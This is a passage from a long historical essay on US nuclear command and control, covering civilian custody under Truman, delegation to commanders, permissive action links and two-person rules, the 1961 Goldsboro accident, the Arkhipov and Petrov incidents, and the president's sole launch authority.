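Stuart Symington, the air force secretary, then compared the bomb to manufactured goods, which improve when salesmen pass on customers' complaints. He mentioned a scientist at Los Alamos who didn't think the country ought to use the bomb. Truman replied that he didn't either, unless it was absolutely necessary. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. "It is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people." He said they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Three years earlier, drafts of his radio speech had called Hiroshima "purely a military base".

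Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, complained that 98% of the money for atomic energy was going to weapons, which he said made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Truman ended the meeting by saying that this was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around".

Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request, and on 24 July he announced publicly that custody would stay with the civil authorities. In a letter to Forrestal he gave more administrative reasons, including that custody was closely connected to weapons research and that the existing arrangements were efficient. Forrestal understood that Truman might reconsider after the November election.

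### NSC-30 and the right to decide

The refusal kept the bombs away from the services but did not settle who could order an attack if they ever received them. Royall had raised this question in May, in a memorandum to the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy. He suggested that the authority to use atomic bombs might belong to the Joint Chiefs, the president or some other official. The government still had no written policy on the matter almost three years after Hiroshima.

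The council answered with NSC-30, a top-secret paper that Truman tacitly approved in September 1948. It reserved the decision for the president, "when he considers such decision to be required". This wording did not require him to consult anyone. Wellerstein regards NSC-30 as the first official document to establish sole authority, which had been implicit since Truman's order of August 1945. Military planners would still prepare for atomic war and consider what kinds of target to attack, although the paper also called for political judgment.

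The council did not want to promise restraint because it feared that giving the Soviet Union the slightest reason to think America might not use the bomb could provoke an attack. A few days later, Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but that nobody need doubt he would make it if necessary.

At this point the armed forces neither held the bombs nor had the right to decide on their use. Truman later relaxed his position on custody, but Burr notes that he did not change his basic thinking about use.

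### How the weapons changed hands

By 1950 civilian custody already depended on the military, because the AEC did not have enough staff to run its storage sites alone. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified study by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), is the main source for what followed. It lists eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards, at one permanent storage site, codenamed Baker. Eleven civilians could not have stopped a military service determined to take the bombs, but any officer who took one would have known he was breaking the law.

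Early bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion without a removable nuclear core, called a capsule. Truman could therefore move the rest of a bomb without giving up civilian custody of the capsule. In June 1950 he gave the military 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. After the Korean War began that month, he sent more sets to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, while the capsules stayed with the AEC in the United States.

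On 6 April 1951 Truman authorised the transfer of a small number of capsules to the military, to make complete weapons at Guam. When Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, found out about the Joint Chiefs' request, he phoned the White House and learned that Truman had already decided. Dean called the transfer the end of the AEC's "civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve of atomic weapons". The phrase appears in an AEC paper that a White House aide passed on ten years later (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

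Five days after approving the transfer, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy. Some historians suggest that the transfer helped Truman win the Joint Chiefs' support for removing MacArthur. The timing fits, but the services also had military reasons for wanting complete weapons near the war, which are the reasons the Pentagon study gives. If there was a bargain, Truman gave up some civilian custody to remove a general he could not trust to follow civilian policy.

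In September 1952 Truman accepted that the Defense Department should hold all atomic weapons kept overseas, and as many at home as readiness required. The president would still decide whether to use them. Truman remained cautious about how far to spread the weapons, and told his defense secretary that he did not feel justified in "widening the area of risk".

Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, moved much faster. That June he approved sending capsules overseas to match the non-nuclear parts already there, and in December 1954 he agreed to spread weapons across bases at home and abroad. In August 1955 he made an exception for bombs of more than 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They could go to military bases and ships, but AEC custodians had to control the capsules.

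This arrangement soon caused problems. Some of the large bombs needed their capsules inserted before loading, so a bomber that left a threatened base without a capsule would have to return before it could attack. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, also complained that a civilian custodian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might show an enemy that it carried nuclear weapons. In June 1956 the AEC agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and during transport, and the next year Eisenhower extended this to all the bases concerned. Officers could now hold bombs on behalf of the civilian agency that was supposed to keep the weapons out of military hands. Ramey, a senior member of Congress's atomic energy staff, called such arrangements "fictions" in a paper from about 1960, *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*.

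A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in handing over the weapons that the AEC still held. Eisenhower responded in April 1956 by making the transfer automatic in a defence emergency, which certain military commanders could declare without asking him. In February 1959 he transferred all the weapons at military bases, including the large ones, to the Defense Department, leaving the AEC with only a reserve. A revised procedure in 1960 ended automatic transfer of that reserve and required an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them.

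Censors removed the Pentagon study's yearly split between civilian and military holdings, so the shares below come from Wellerstein and the AEC paper.

| Date | Approximate stockpile | Share in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1948 | 56 | None, apart from short loans for training |
| Mid-1951 | 440 | A small number of complete weapons |
| January 1953 | 1,000 | A few dozen |
| December 1954 | 2,000 | About half, once planned transfers were complete |
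| January 1961 | 18,000 | About 90% |

By 1960 the same problem had arisen with warheads meant for allied forces. American custodians guarded them, and some allied fighter-bombers in Europe stood ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Chet Holifield, a congressman on the atomic energy committee, would accept that the United States still had custody of a bomb attached to an allied plane on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". The Defense and State Departments disagreed.

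### Permission in advance

Predelegation, or giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, would have meant little while civilians held the bombs, because the commanders would still have had to get one. It became practical once the services had thousands. In 1956 Eisenhower gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. A broader authorisation, dated 22 May 1957, let the armed forces use them in specified circumstances when there was no time to get a decision from the president or someone acting for him. Feaver and Geers took the title of their study, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, from its wording. Eisenhower wrote parts of the documents himself and asked for the commanders to be briefed so that they all understood the documents the same way.

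Between Dwight Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's in the mid-1970s, up to seven senior commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's staff secretary showed John F. Kennedy the book of authorisations the day before Kennedy took office in 1961. By 1968 the instructions included a plan for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that commanders could attack only one of the two countries and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these permissions in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any exist today.

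Without predelegation, retaliation after the president's death would depend on the line of succession, which runs through the vice president and congressional leaders to the cabinet. An attack on Washington might kill most of them, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Advance instructions require almost no resources and can be as narrow as the president likes, and he can take back control if communications are restored.

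A commander who must be able to act alone needs everything required to issue a valid launch order, so he could make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers think this risk is easier to justify for air-defence weapons, which must be fired quickly and would mostly explode over the United States and Canada, than for weapons that would hit enemy territory and invite retaliation.

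Eisenhower's wish for all the commanders to be "of one mind" was optimistic. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians gathering their planes for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off. Such a gathering might instead be an exercise or a precaution, and LeMay himself would have judged whether an attack was coming.

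### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver distinguishes between assertive control, in which political leaders keep the ability to use nuclear weapons, and delegative control, in which they pass it down to military commanders. Assertive control gives more weight to the "never" side of his dilemma, and delegative control to the "always" side. In 1948, when every American bomb was in civilian custody, the United States was an extreme case of assertive control. By 1958 it had moved a long way towards delegative control.

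*Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) objects that this division treats a state's choice as fixed. Someone in the armed forces must eventually be able to fire a weapon, so every state delegates at some point, and the useful question is when. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) makes the same argument and places the Cold War United States among the states that delegated in peacetime. Its bomber crews on airborne alert could physically deliver their weapons, and its submarine crews could launch even if they lost contact with the government.

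He uses China as a contrast. States guard these arrangements closely, so public evidence is limited, but he judged in 2019 that China's leaders would keep the ability to launch in their own hands until very late in a war, perhaps until after a nuclear attack on China. This lowers the risk that a frightened or disobedient officer will start a nuclear war. But China might be unable to retaliate if an attack destroyed the leadership or its communications. The policy therefore depends on a command system that can survive a nuclear attack, which nobody can fully test beforehand.

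### The law or the president?

The Atomic Energy Act did not require Truman to refuse Forrestal in 1948. The Defense Department's chief lawyer advised in April 1950 that the president could transfer complete bombs to the department and that no law prevented it from receiving them. Truman used the Act's transfer clause for a few weapons, and Eisenhower used it for thousands. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 but left the clause essentially the same. Since custody changed almost completely while the law hardly changed, the law cannot have been what kept the bombs in civilian hands.

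The Act did make Truman's choice easier. Without it, the army would have kept the bombs it already had, and he would have had to take them away instead of just turning down a request. The Act also gave the president a civilian adviser with a strong interest in opposing the transfer, but how hard the adviser resisted depended on who held the job. Lilienthal fought for custody because he believed that an agency's first years would determine its later powers, and later commissioners fought less hard. The AEC paper dates the end of any concerted effort to keep custody to the spring of 1956.

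Wellerstein adds two other causes. The Soviet bomb made speed seem more important, and newer weapons had sealed cores that custodians could not remove and store separately. He cautions against overstating the role of engineering, because designers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the priority.

He also suspects that the early caution prevented disasters, particularly when the United States was responding to Soviet moves in Europe and Chinese moves in Asia. That is plausible but impossible to check, because nobody knows what commanders with their own bombs would have done during the Berlin blockade. A stronger law might have required Congress or the AEC to approve each transfer. In 1960 Senator Clinton Anderson proposed requiring congressional approval for joint possession arrangements with allies, but by then the American armed forces already held most of the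 stockpile.

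## Locks, two-person rules and weapon design

By the end of 1960 the American armed forces held most of the country's nuclear weapons, some of them mounted under aircraft that allied pilots would fly. Engineers looked for ways to let one person hold a weapon while someone else decided whether it would work. They also had to make sure that a crash or fire would not set it off.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

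In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured fifteen nuclear sites in eight NATO countries. Chet Holifield, who led the group, described the trip to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a secret hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He said the United States officially had custody of the weapons, but it was "just a token custody". He worried about sabotage and spying in countries with unstable governments. One base relied on ordinary commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

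Harold Agnew, a physicist travelling with the group as a consultant, suggested an electronic device, with its master control in American hands, to protect the weapons against seizure or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". The idea became the permissive action link, which blocks the weapon's arming circuits. The early version that Agnew showed the committee had a four-digit code and needed two custodians, who each knew only two of the digits, so neither could unlock the weapon alone.

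President Kennedy took the committee's worries seriously enough to stop sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with locks, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The locks therefore also made it easier to resume sending the weapons to allies.

In May 1962 his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on what the locks could do. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

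- stopping a single deranged person from using a weapon;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

He thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not guarantee that a captured weapon would be useless, and he recommended more research on that.

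Wiesner also gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest, at about $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. The most expensive, at about $23.4 million, covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American units and aircraft carriers. Kennedy chose this option on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) (NSAM 160).

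The order did not settle who would hold the codes. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold them, and that headquarters could release them in an emergency to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to use as one without a lock.

### Why officers resisted

Nearly all the senior commanders opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they put readiness first. Lemnitzer told the congressmen that the locks had a use where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he wanted to be very careful about putting them on weapons entirely in American hands. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, he said, American units might be unable to use their weapons and so be "disarmed in effect".

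Holifield partly agreed. He had wanted protection against saboteurs in allied countries, and he thought locks on American ships would cause needless delay. Kennedy's programme was broader because Wiesner also wanted to restrain "our own" forces. Officials changed the device's name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link to placate the armed services, because the new name sounded less like a restriction.

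NSAM 160 applied only to weapons for NATO. Other forces received coded locks later, and American missile submarines did without them until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that the air force had set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. If he was right, the locks provided no protection even though they worked. The air force has denied that it set the code to zeros.

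### When two people are safer than one

Splitting a code is one use of the two-person rule. In October 1961 Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, recommended a broader version, in which nobody would ever have access to a weapon alone. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the report and a history of weapon safety by William Stevens, a Sandia engineer who helped write the report. Stevens describes a switch that engineers added to bomber cockpits because they thought it was "too easy to arm a bomb". The switch required a second crew member to confirm that the crew meant to release a bomb.

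Suppose each of two officers would go along with an improper act on 1 occasion in 100. If their failures are independent, both will go along with it on 1 occasion in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), a hundredth of the rate with one officer.

People who work together often fail for the same reason, however. They may have read the same false report or had the same poor training, or both may be afraid of the same commander. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each officer's failures have a cause that affects both of them. The shared causes then produce a joint failure on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of occasions. Each officer also has an independent failure rate of 0.009, so

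P(both fail) = 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081

This is about once in 925. The system is still about nine times safer than one officer alone, but nearly eleven times more dangerous than first calculated.

| People who must agree | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 999 |

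Adding a third officer hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from causes that would affect all three. Reducing those causes helps much more. If only a hundredth of failures had a common cause, two officers would fail together about once in 5,050 occasions. So it is worth choosing officers with different training, giving them separate information and making sure that neither can punish the other for refusing.

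The real share of failures that have a common cause is unknown and probably varies a lot. In 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. Several crews were supposed to check whether the missiles carried real warheads, but they skipped the check or did it badly, so requiring several checks gave little protection. Scott Sagan has argued that extra guards can make nuclear weapons less secure, because each guard may relax when others are watching and leaders who feel well protected may take more risks.

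Requiring two people also makes it harder to meet the "always" side of Feaver's dilemma. If each officer refuses or is unable to carry out a proper order 1 time in 100, requiring both raises the chance of a failed launch from 1% to 1.99%. The United States accepts that added risk for everyone who handles the weapons, but not for the president's decision to use them.

### From removable cores to sealed weapons

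Codes and two-person rules do little to prevent a weapon from exploding by accident. Storing the capsules separately had made a nuclear accident almost impossible, but the sealed weapons of the late 1950s lacked that protection.

In August 1958 an officer told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero". But six months later, a young physicist named Carl Carlson described safety as a matter of "playing percentages" in a Sandia study, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Carlson put the risk of a detonation with no human error at one in a hundred million. He also worried about mistakes, sabotage and impulsive acts by people near the weapons, and that a government might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

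By then, designers were working towards one-point safety. The conventional explosives in this kind of weapon must squeeze the core evenly from all sides at once to produce a nuclear explosion. A fire or a bullet will usually set them off at one point, and a one-point-safe weapon then produces essentially no nuclear yield. It may still scatter plutonium, as bombs did when the bombers carrying them crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

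One-point safety does not help if the weapon's own firing system sends the signal to detonate. This is what nearly happened in North Carolina.

### Goldsboro, 24 January 1961

Four days after Kennedy took office, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

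The first bomb went through almost the whole sequence of a real attack. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out safety pins that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit. The fall then pulled out the arming rods and started a generator. Pressure switches detected the drop, the parachute opened, the timer ran, and the bomb sent its firing signal when it hit the ground. An arming switch, which the crew had left on "safe", stopped the signal from setting off the explosives.

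The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the bomb buried itself deep in a muddy field before its timer had finished. The impact turned its arming switch to the "armed" position but also broke the electrical contacts inside. Recovery crews never found part of the bomb.

Experts have disagreed about how near the first bomb came to exploding. Sandia's investigators reported in February 1961 that the main safety device had prevented a detonation, as intended. In 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. In 1969 a Sandia supervisor, Parker Jones, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb.

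*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which the laboratory's engineers explain that one can say either that the bomb worked exactly as designed or that every switch but one operated. They add that switches of the same kind as the one that had not operated had moved by accident in about thirty incidents.

These accounts mostly agree about what happened inside the bomb but differ over how reassuring the last switch is. Counting the safety features overstates how well the bomb was protected, because the rods, pressure switches and timer all depended on whether the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling. The break-up of the aircraft met that condition for all of them at once, which makes Goldsboro a common-cause failure in hardware.

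The arming switch did not depend on the bomb's fall, but nobody can calculate from the published record how likely it was to fail that night. Thirty accidental operations suggest the chance was far higher than one in a million. Engineers had approved a better switch for this type of bomb a year earlier, but neither of the two bombs that fell had it yet.

### The requirements of 1968

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who headed the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance that a weapon would produce a nuclear detonation before receiving its arming signal. The chance had to be below 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and below 1 in a million in any one accident, such as a crash or fire. A separate rule, for one-point safety, required that if the explosives went off at any single point, the chance of a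 nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT also be below 1 in a million.

The unit in such a rule matters as much as the number. Earlier standards often didn't specify whether "one in a million" applied to one weapon or thousands, or to one year or a lifetime. The National Security Archive describes the 1968 standard as an annual limit for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, but Walske's letter set one limit per weapon, for normal conditions, and another per accident. If all 30,000 American weapons of the period had met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any of them would detonate in those conditions during their lifetimes would have been about 1 in 33,000. In a thousand accidents with weapons that met the accident limit, the chance of a detonation would be about 1 in 1,000.

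Engineers cannot crash enough bombs to measure a very small chance of accidental detonation. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts reviewed the existing stockpile and found that they could not say how unsafe some weapons would be in a severe accident. They came to rely more on design principles that did not require a risk estimate for every kind of fire or crash. A barrier isolates the detonators from stray electricity, and the connection through it closes only for a signal so distinctive that an accident is very unlikely to imitate it. A part that the weapon needs to detonate is also designed to fail early in a fire, before the barrier does.

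The new designs did not make the thousands of older weapons still on alert any safer. In 1974 Sandia's vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be modified or retired. Stevens recalls that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. When Sandia's staff showed officials a board of weapon parts burned and crushed in tests, some of the officials were furious. Senior officials reasoned that there had never been an accidental detonation, so they could keep studying the problem and replace the weapons gradually.

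The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but problems remained, including a short-range missile that bombers on alert carried. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned it from alert aircraft in peacetime only in 1990, after a senator took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* exposed the issue.

### Are accidents normal?

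In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, meaning parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because each new device is another part that can interact with the rest.

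A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few accidents. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. They found that these organisations had plenty of backup, constant training, leaders who put safety first and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. Even a low-ranking sailor can halt a landing on a carrier. The organisations also learned from small errors before they grew into large ones.

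In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested normal accident theory against high-reliability theory by studying the American nuclear command. The case should have favored high-reliability theory, but he found a long series of near misses.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the one that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had mistaken a satellite for a missile because it appeared over the horizon while they were running a test tape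 of such an attack.

The Greenland crash is the clearest example of Perrow's point about backups. The air force kept an armed B-52 flying near the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if contact with the station was lost, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the plane had hit the station, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders in America might have mistaken the accident for the attack that the plane was there to detect.

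La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations work well, and had never claimed they would stay accident-free. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because if no disaster happens, its supporters can say that it has not happened yet. The main fact against it is that no nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, despite many crashes and fires.

Sagan gave the armed forces some credit. He concluded, in a passage Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the commands did their job "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone could reasonably have expected. He thought politicians had asked them to do the impossible. The history of the 1970s and 1980s supports the pessimists on one important point, because the officials who controlled the stockpile took many years to act on what engineers had learned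 from Goldsboro.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

Vasily Arkhipov is one of the two people, both Soviet officers, most often credited with preventing a nuclear war. In October 1962, American ships were dropping small signalling charges to force his submarine, B-59, to the surface. It was extremely hot on board, the batteries were nearly flat and the crew had lost contact with Moscow. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov is usually credited with talking him down. According to Vadim Orlov, the crew member who told the story, Savitsky calmed down after speaking with Arkhipov and the political officer.

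There is only thin evidence for the claim, made in many retellings, that a formal rule required all three men to agree before firing. Savitsky may simply have listened to Arkhipov as a respected colleague, and he might have backed down without him. If the rule did exist, it worked, but Arkhipov was there partly by chance. He was chief of staff of the whole submarine group, and most of its boats had no officer of similar rank to challenge the captain.

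Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. The computers reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He later called his decision a 50–50 guess. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

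Petrov could not launch anything himself, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is exaggerated. Commanders above him would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack, and political leaders would have had to order a response. But if he had endorsed the alarm, it would have reached them at a very tense time, and they would have had only minutes to decide. By his own account, his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have followed the instructions, whereas he had a civilian engineering education.

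If Petrov was right about his colleagues, a second, typical officer would have added little protection, because he would have trusted the same screen and obeyed the same manual. Petrov helped because he judged the evidence differently. Procedures can make such a person more likely to be present and give him the right to object, but they cannot ensure that he will be correct. Savitsky was also using his judgement. People remember the officers whose judgement turned out well, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often judgement can be trusted.

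### Sharing safety technology with rivals

An American president depends on Soviet or Chinese safeguards almost as much as on his own, since a foreign accident could start a war. Governments therefore have a reason to share their best locks and safety designs with rivals, but the United States has done so only in some cases. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) compares four cases and argues that the type of technology helps explain the difference.

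The Kennedy administration was willing to share the idea of a coded lock, which is simple and reveals almost nothing about how to build a bomb. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. More advanced devices are part of the weapon's internal design, so a careless explanation may reveal how the weapon works. Explaining them properly also takes practical knowledge that scientists pass on by working together. Ding argues that scientists can share such knowledge safely only after years of cooperation have built trust.

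American laboratories shared complex technology with their Russian counterparts between 1994 and 2007. They withheld this technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its nuclear tests of 1998. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. But in 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended.

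American officials feared that sharing lock technology with Pakistan would reveal too much about their own weapons, and lawyers worried that it might violate the treaty that forbids helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistani officers were wary that a lock of American design might contain a hidden way for the Americans to disable the weapon. The United States instead provided training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites.

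Ding's explanation fits these four cases, but with so few it is difficult to separate the effects of technology from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s was fairly friendly and short of money to protect its weapons, so the United States had unusually strong reasons to help. Another argument for withholding safety technology, apart from secrecy, is that a government with better locks may feel able to send its weapons out to more units, as Kennedy did in Europe.

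Politics has clearly caused much of the decline in cooperation since then. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing. NTI (2026), a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry between the two countries has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Specialists from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026, but occasional meetings are a poor substitute for the years of joint work that Ding thinks the more complex devices require.

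## Checks on the person who can order an attack

Two-person rules and coded locks restrain the people who handle American nuclear weapons, but not the president, who has sole authority to order an attack. The rest of the system exists to make sure his order is carried out.

This arrangement began as a safeguard. When NSC-30 reserved the decision for the president in 1948, Truman wanted to restrain his generals. In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019) cites the political scientist Paul Bracken's comparison of civilian authority to a safety catch on the military's trigger. Wellerstein thinks this was probably accurate at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times rejected more warlike advice from their officers. But the arrangement provides no protection if the president is the one who wants to attack. Wellerstein's impression is that American generals now rarely argue for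 using nuclear weapons, so the president may now be more likely than the generals to want to use them, though the rule has not changed.

### How an American launch order works

Feaver told the Senate in 2017 to distinguish between two situations. In one, the military wakes the president because sensors have detected incoming missiles. In the other, the president wakes the military because he wants to attack. The procedure is much the same in both, but in the first the president has only minutes to decide.

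1. **Advice.** If the warning system detects an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, who give him their assessment of it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), which does research for Congress. A military aide who travels with him carries a briefcase, the "football", containing the attack options. He need not consult any of the advisers or follow their advice.
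2. **Authentication.** An officer at the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card he carries. The code proves who is speaking. It is no evidence that he is sober, well informed or acting lawfully.
3. **Transmission.** A senior officer, either the head of Strategic Command or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, passes the order on, and the crews receive it as a short coded message. Wellerstein finds the public record hazy on the exact route, and there may be several.
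4. **Execution.** The crews check the message against codes in their safes, and at least two officers act together to launch. Land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision, and submarine missiles about fifteen. Nobody can call them back.

The defense secretary's role in ordering a nuclear attack is mainly advisory, and a determined president could go around him, according to William Perry, a former defense secretary. Many people believe that the secretary must confirm the order, and laws of 1958 and 1986 do run the normal chain of command from the president through the secretary to the commanders. But the 1986 law lets the president direct otherwise, and Wellerstein presumes that classified presidential orders on nuclear procedure do so. No statute sets a procedure for ordering a nuclear attack.

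Officers further down the chain of command also have no veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), military leaders must transmit and implement the president's order. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, service members must carry out every legal order to launch. They have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, but no right to refuse a legal one because it is foolish.

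### Why have one decider?

The usual argument against requiring a second official to agree is that there may not be time. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine perhaps half that. Once the military had detected the launch and briefed the president, he might have less than ten minutes, and finding a second official could use them up. This matters only if the United States needs to fire before the warheads land. Perry and Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, argued that it should instead be confident that it can absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards. Wellerstein accepts that this would remove much of the time pressure on the United States, but he doubts that the problem is so easy to dismiss for India and Pakistan.

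The second argument is about deterrence. If an attack needed two people's consent, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating one of them. In *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published by War on the Rocks, the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green offers some evidence that rivals notice such requirements. In 1977 the CIA learned that the Soviet Union required several people to authorise a launch. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Carter that the Soviets might find it hard to launch while under attack unless the three men he thought were involved stayed in constant touch, with "no separate vacations". Green links this and other discoveries about Soviet weaknesses to a more aggressive American nuclear posture in Carter's last three years.

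*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a study of all nine nuclear states, however, found no evidence that adversaries regard states with collective decisions as less credible. This finding is compatible with Brzezinski's worry, which was about how fast the Soviets could respond, not whether they would. Wellerstein also suggests removing the enemy's incentive by having the system revert to a single decider in circumstances fixed in advance, such as the death of the second person.

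Green also argues that responsibility for a decision about national survival should rest with the president, because only the president has won a nationwide election. He overstates this by calling the presidency the one office elected by a majority of the nation, since Donald Trump lost the popular vote in 2016. The vice president also wins the same election on the same ticket. Civilian control does not require giving the authority to one person, since two civilians could share it and still keep it from the generals.

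### What one person can get wrong

Wellerstein thinks the more likely danger is a sane president who makes a terrible decision in a crisis, perhaps encouraged by belligerent advisers, when a nuclear order would not seem strange to anyone. Critics usually picture a president who goes mad and unexpectedly orders an attack. Wellerstein considers this a poor test because it is the case in which everyone else would be quickest to object, and mental illness can be subtle and methodical.

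A person who decides alone is also easier to mislead. Truman had the authority to stop the bombing of Hiroshima, but if Wellerstein is right about what Truman believed, he did not know there was a reason to stop it. A president today might act on a false warning like the one Petrov doubted, or on a briefing that leaves out the reasons for doubt. A second person would help only if they had another source of information.

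### Would officers refuse?

Defenders of sole authority often argue that the president cannot launch weapons himself, and that the officers who can would disobey an outrageous order. Green expects that an unexpected attack order in peacetime would more likely lead to a "soft coup" than to a nuclear explosion. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and justification before launching.

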